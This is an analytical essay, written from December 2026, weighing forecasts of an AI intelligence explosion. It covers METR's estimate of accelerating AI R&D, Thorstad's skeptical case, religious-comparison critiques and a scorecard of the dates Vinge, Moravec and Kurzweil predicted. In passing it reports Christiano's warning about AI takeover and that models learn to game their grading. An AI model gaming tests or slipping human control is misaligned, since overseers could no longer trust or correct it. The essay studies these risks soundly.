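On 5 November 2026 the evaluation group METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster too.

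Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The doubled pace is an estimate from data, AI's share in it is METR's judgment, and Anthropic's conclusion that it met the threshold rests largely on a forecast.

The pace could also double without an explosion. If *k* is again the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to, feedback eventually makes steady human research 1/(1 − *k*) times as fast. A *k* of one half would double the pace and leave it there, while an explosion needs a *k* of 1. The real value could be higher than one half, since researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period and some recent improvements haven't yet had their full effect. It may also rise as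 the models get better. If METR is right about the cause, its figure shows that the feedback exists, but not how strong it will become.

Two warnings given in Toronto that month were only forecasts. At the Hinton Lectures, Paul Christiano told the audience that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", *Forbes Australia* reported. He worried that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Laboratories have seen models do this many times, and Wiener described the problem in 1960, but no one has measured a link between gaming tests and a takeover. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Unlike Hinton's warning, Christiano's came with a time frame, so people will be able to check it by the end of 2029.

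That month Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, argued in Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* that AI research demands less intellectually than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis did, so models can automate it. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained self-improvement. His argument assumes that intellectual tasks can be ranked on a single scale of difficulty. A computer can check every line of a proof, but researchers have to use time and computing power to find out whether a new training method works. Wang partly admits this, since the hurdles he still sees for AI are know-how, "plumbing, and experimentation".

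### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Those hurdles are central to the most careful skeptical argument of recent years. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore doesn't count against him. He attacks the further claim that machine intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. To show how strong that claim is, he takes a growth model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In that model the first doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months, and the curve goes to infinity at month 18, only days after passing a thousand times its starting level. He offers five reasons for doubt:

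1. *The claim is extraordinary.* It starts with a low probability, so it needs a great deal of evidence.
2. *Good ideas get harder to find.* People who fish in a pond catch the easy fish first. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and in the 2000s to less than one.
3. *A single slow step can delay everything.* If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole becomes at most ten times as fast.
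4. *Matter and energy run out.* Chipmakers already build transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new factories cost billions of dollars.
5. *Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.* In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in performance.

Thorstad also examines Chalmers's third premise, that a more intelligent machine can design machines that are more intelligent in proportion, which Chalmers had wanted his 26 commentators to examine. Chalmers had supported it with one observation, suggesting that Alan Turing differed only a little from an average person but designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single point from the very start of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, so it can't show that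 the proportion holds after many rounds of improvement. He adds that plenty of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still couldn't have designed a computer. Both objections succeed, and they leave the premise without much support.

The five reasons vary in strength. The third sets a ceiling, but in Thorstad's example that ceiling is a tenfold speedup in research, which would fit a decade of progress into a year. That would be an upheaval, though not infinite growth. The second reason, that problems get harder, is well documented for human researchers. Thorstad says it would apply equally to machines, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them. That is true, but as with the figures on Moore's law, the outcome depends on whether the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

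The fifth reason depends on the choice of scale. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, on which every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to propose a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and said that nobody had offered a plausible one. A year later METR offered one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which found that the length of software tasks that the best models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Task length is closer than a chess rating to what employers and laboratories care about, though people can dispute whether it measures intelligence.

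Thorstad's first reason puts the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion. That is fair when deciding whether to believe them, but someone who then plans as though nothing unusual will happen makes Aaronson's mistake. A reader can accept everything in the paper and still think a tenfold acceleration is likely enough to prepare for.

### The religious comparison turns to the companies

When McClellan called the Extropians a cult in 1995 and Zorpette wrote about the rapture of the geeks in 2008, they were describing enthusiasts with little power. By 2023, people with related ideas ran or financed some of the most valuable companies in the world. Critics still compared these ideas to religion, but having earlier treated them as too strange for serious people, they now objected that a few rich men were acting on them.

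Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had helped lead Google's AI ethics research, and the philosopher Émile Torres made the most ambitious version of this argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace them to twentieth-century eugenics, which aimed to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. They argue that this ancestry explains why so many laboratories treat artificial general intelligence as an obvious goal. They also argue that trying to build it concentrates power and harms marginalized people, while those leading the effort speak of benefiting humanity.

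James Hughes, who had himself cataloged the movement's millennial habits, replied in 2023, when Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres were already using the acronym TESCREAL in public. He and Eli Sennesh argued that the term treats groups with very different politics as one conspiracy and ignores transhumanists on the left. An idea's origins are also a poor guide to whether it is true or useful. Researchers of every political view rely on the statistical measure of correlation, which was introduced by Francis Galton, who also coined the word "eugenics".

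Gebru and Torres also argue, without relying on history, that nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything. Engineers can test a system built for a particular purpose because they know what it is supposed to do. This is a serious objection to building such machines, and some of the people on their list agree that they should not be built. Yudkowsky, a rationalist and singularitarian by any definition, now campaigns to stop the same companies from building them.

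Bareis and colleagues examined the academic literature instead of the movement. In September 2024 they searched two databases for papers on existential risk from AI and found 233. After removing duplicates and less relevant papers, they read 81 closely. Many authors assumed without evidence that machines would become conscious, and some showed what the reviewers call an "almost messianic confidence". Others calculated probabilities for events that nobody knows how to model. Almost none discussed the chips, electricity, money and politics on which AI depends. Thorstad and Leggett were among the few exceptions. Leggett argued that the corporate market is already an uncontrolled superhuman system.

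The criticism about consciousness is fair to those papers but does not apply to Good and Chalmers, whose arguments need only machines that can do the work. The papers' omission of chips and power stations is a more serious fault, since anyone who predicts rapid growth should say what will supply it. However, Bareis and colleagues' conclusions are limited by their sample, which included only peer-reviewed work and so left out most of the laboratories' own reports and much of the forecasting research. They also say that ties between Vance and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move existential risk to the center of American policy, but Vance and Andreessen have both spoken against that agenda.

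In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen placed people worried about AI in a long Western tradition of millenarianism and said they had all the hallmarks of an apocalypse cult. Hinton and the heads of three laboratories had just signed the one-sentence statement about extinction. Andreessen, an investor who wanted lighter regulation, and critics who wanted to restrain investors were thus each comparing the other side to religious believers.

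Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, applied the religious comparison to the technology industry as a whole. *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* starts with a real church, Way of the Future. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who had made a fortune from self-driving cars, registered it with the US tax authorities for the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". He closed it in 2021 and announced in 2023 that he was starting again, with a "couple thousand people". Epstein then turns to Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from Yudkowsky's site LessWrong, in which a future superintelligence tortures everyone who knew it might exist and didn't help to build it, an obvious parallel with hell. Epstein presents the Basilisk as a larger and more influential community of belief than Levandowski's church, but he doesn't identify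 any members, and Yudkowsky banned discussion of it.

Epstein explains these cases by fear of death. He argues that people developed religious patterns to cope with their anxieties, and that secular people with the same anxieties repeat those patterns. This may well be true of Levandowski and Kurzweil, but it doesn't fit Hofstadter, whose new belief made his anxieties worse.

In *The AI Apocalypse*, the critic Ruby Thelot (2026) sets out six stages that most stories of the end share: a spoiled world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to everyone's survival, a rescue and a utopia. AI fits all six, with mass unemployment as the trials and the researcher who makes machines safe as the savior. Thelot infers that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". But Thelot's own example of a rescue in a secular story, scientists who work out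 at the last second how to divert an asteroid, counts against this inference. Asteroids do hit the earth, and a government that ignored an astronomer's warning because the warning fit the six stages would be making a fatal mistake.

Thelot's argument is stronger on another question, "Who gets to be saved?" Christian prophecy divides people into the saved and the damned. Thelot counts Altman, Musk, Bostrom and Kurzweil among the men who promise rescue by technology. These men are mostly Western and wealthy, and people like them would be the first able to upload their minds or leave the planet. Hibbard had raised the same worry in 2010 without any theology. The worry doesn't depend on the forecasts being false, and it becomes more pressing if they are true.

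Geraci, whose parallels between robotics and apocalyptic literature underlie much of this writing, has gone back to describing without judging. In *Religion among Robots*, Geraci (2024) said he neither supported nor rejected the new forms of salvation, though he still thought artificial general intelligence was far away.

Many of these critics suspect that the companies exaggerate. Bareis and colleagues write that powerful corporations promote the story of general intelligence to raise their own value, and a company that warns of its product's power is also advertising it. Outsiders can sometimes test this suspicion. If Anthropic were inflating its progress, an evaluator with access to internal data should find less acceleration than the company reported. METR found that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had understated the acceleration. This one case doesn't clear the whole industry, and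 Anthropic controlled what METR could publish. Still, such evidence can settle whether companies exaggerate, unlike the forecasts' resemblance to the Book of Revelation.

### The early dates in December 2026

Three of the early forecasters named years that have now arrived or are close.

| Forecast | Date given | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge: the means to create superhuman intelligence | By 2023, and no later than 2030 | Machines surpass people in some fields |
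| Vinge: the end of the human era | Shortly afterward | Has not happened |
| Moravec: robots equal to people | About 2028, later about 2040 | Robots lag well behind programs |
| Kurzweil: machines equal to people | 2029 | Open; true of many mental tasks |
| Kurzweil: a $1,000 computer with a thousand times the brain's power | 2029 | Short by a factor of thousands |
| Kurzweil: working models of every region of the brain | Late 2020s | Far off |
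| Kurzweil: the singularity | 2045 | Open |

Vinge, who died in March 2024, predicted only that "the technological means" to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. On a generous reading he was right, because the methods behind today's systems, large neural networks trained on text and then with reward, were in use by 2023. A stricter reading would require the superhuman intelligence itself. Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* argues that it has arrived in a "jagged" form. A machine can be superintelligent and still do some things badly, just as people are intelligent even though chimpanzees have better working memory. That is reasonable, but Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people at *all* intellectual activities. Litt, after conceding his bet, still thought that models couldn't do certain kinds of high-quality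 research, though he expected them to learn before long.

Four years remain in Vinge's range. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates the time between AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that is obviously smarter than the greatest human geniuses in 90 percent of fields. He gives a 25 percent chance that it will take less than a year, 50 percent less than four years, and 75 percent less than ten. If the first kind of AI appeared this month, he would give about even odds that the second would appear before Vinge's range ends. He argues that in many domains AI went from below a child's level to an expert's in a few years, and that the distance from expert to genius is shorter. This assumes that progress continues at a similar pace after models surpass the people whose work they learned from.

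Vinge had also said that if his forecast failed, improvements in hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s. This partly happened when the speed of individual processors stalled around 2005 because faster chips overheated. Manufacturers instead put many processors on each chip, which turned out to suit neural networks very well. A strict reader in 2008 could have mistakenly counted the stall against Vinge.

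Moravec was nearly right about the hardware but wrong about the order of events. *Robot* predicts machines with the abilities of a mouse around 2020 and a monkey around 2030, with human reasoning last. Programs that reason and write came first, and Noahpinion still lists highly capable robots among the things AI would need to take control of the planet. Moravec had less excuse for this mistake than most people, because he was famous for observing that adult tasks such as checkers are easy for computers, while a one-year-old's skills of seeing and moving are very hard.

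In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview on the website of the management writer Tom Peters, Kurzweil says that scientists will have models of all the brain's regions by the late 2020s, and that engineers will run them on $1,000 computers a thousand times more powerful than a brain. By his own estimate of the brain, such a computer would perform 10 billion billion operations per second. A graphics card that went on sale for $999 in January 2025 performs about 2 million billion at its lowest precision, or about one 5,000th as many. As for the models, in 2024 neuroscientists completed a map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

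Both steps by which Kurzweil expected to reach human-level machines in 2029 will almost certainly fail, but the date may still turn out to be close. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would by then pass a strict Turing test, in which each judge questions each candidate for two hours. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges in five-minute conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. Engineers achieved this by training networks on human writing in very expensive data centers, without copying the brain or waiting for cheap computers. Kurzweil's predictions about survival depended much more on copying the brain, and nothing suggests they are on schedule.

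Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Stuart Russell, described this discomfort in a comment on Aaronson's post. He thought some of Kurzweil's predictions rested on little more than the fact that some things follow exponential curves. But he acknowledged that many of them had come true and that Kurzweil's record was better than his own. He had never resolved the conflict, and over the years he had leaned more toward Kurzweil's side.
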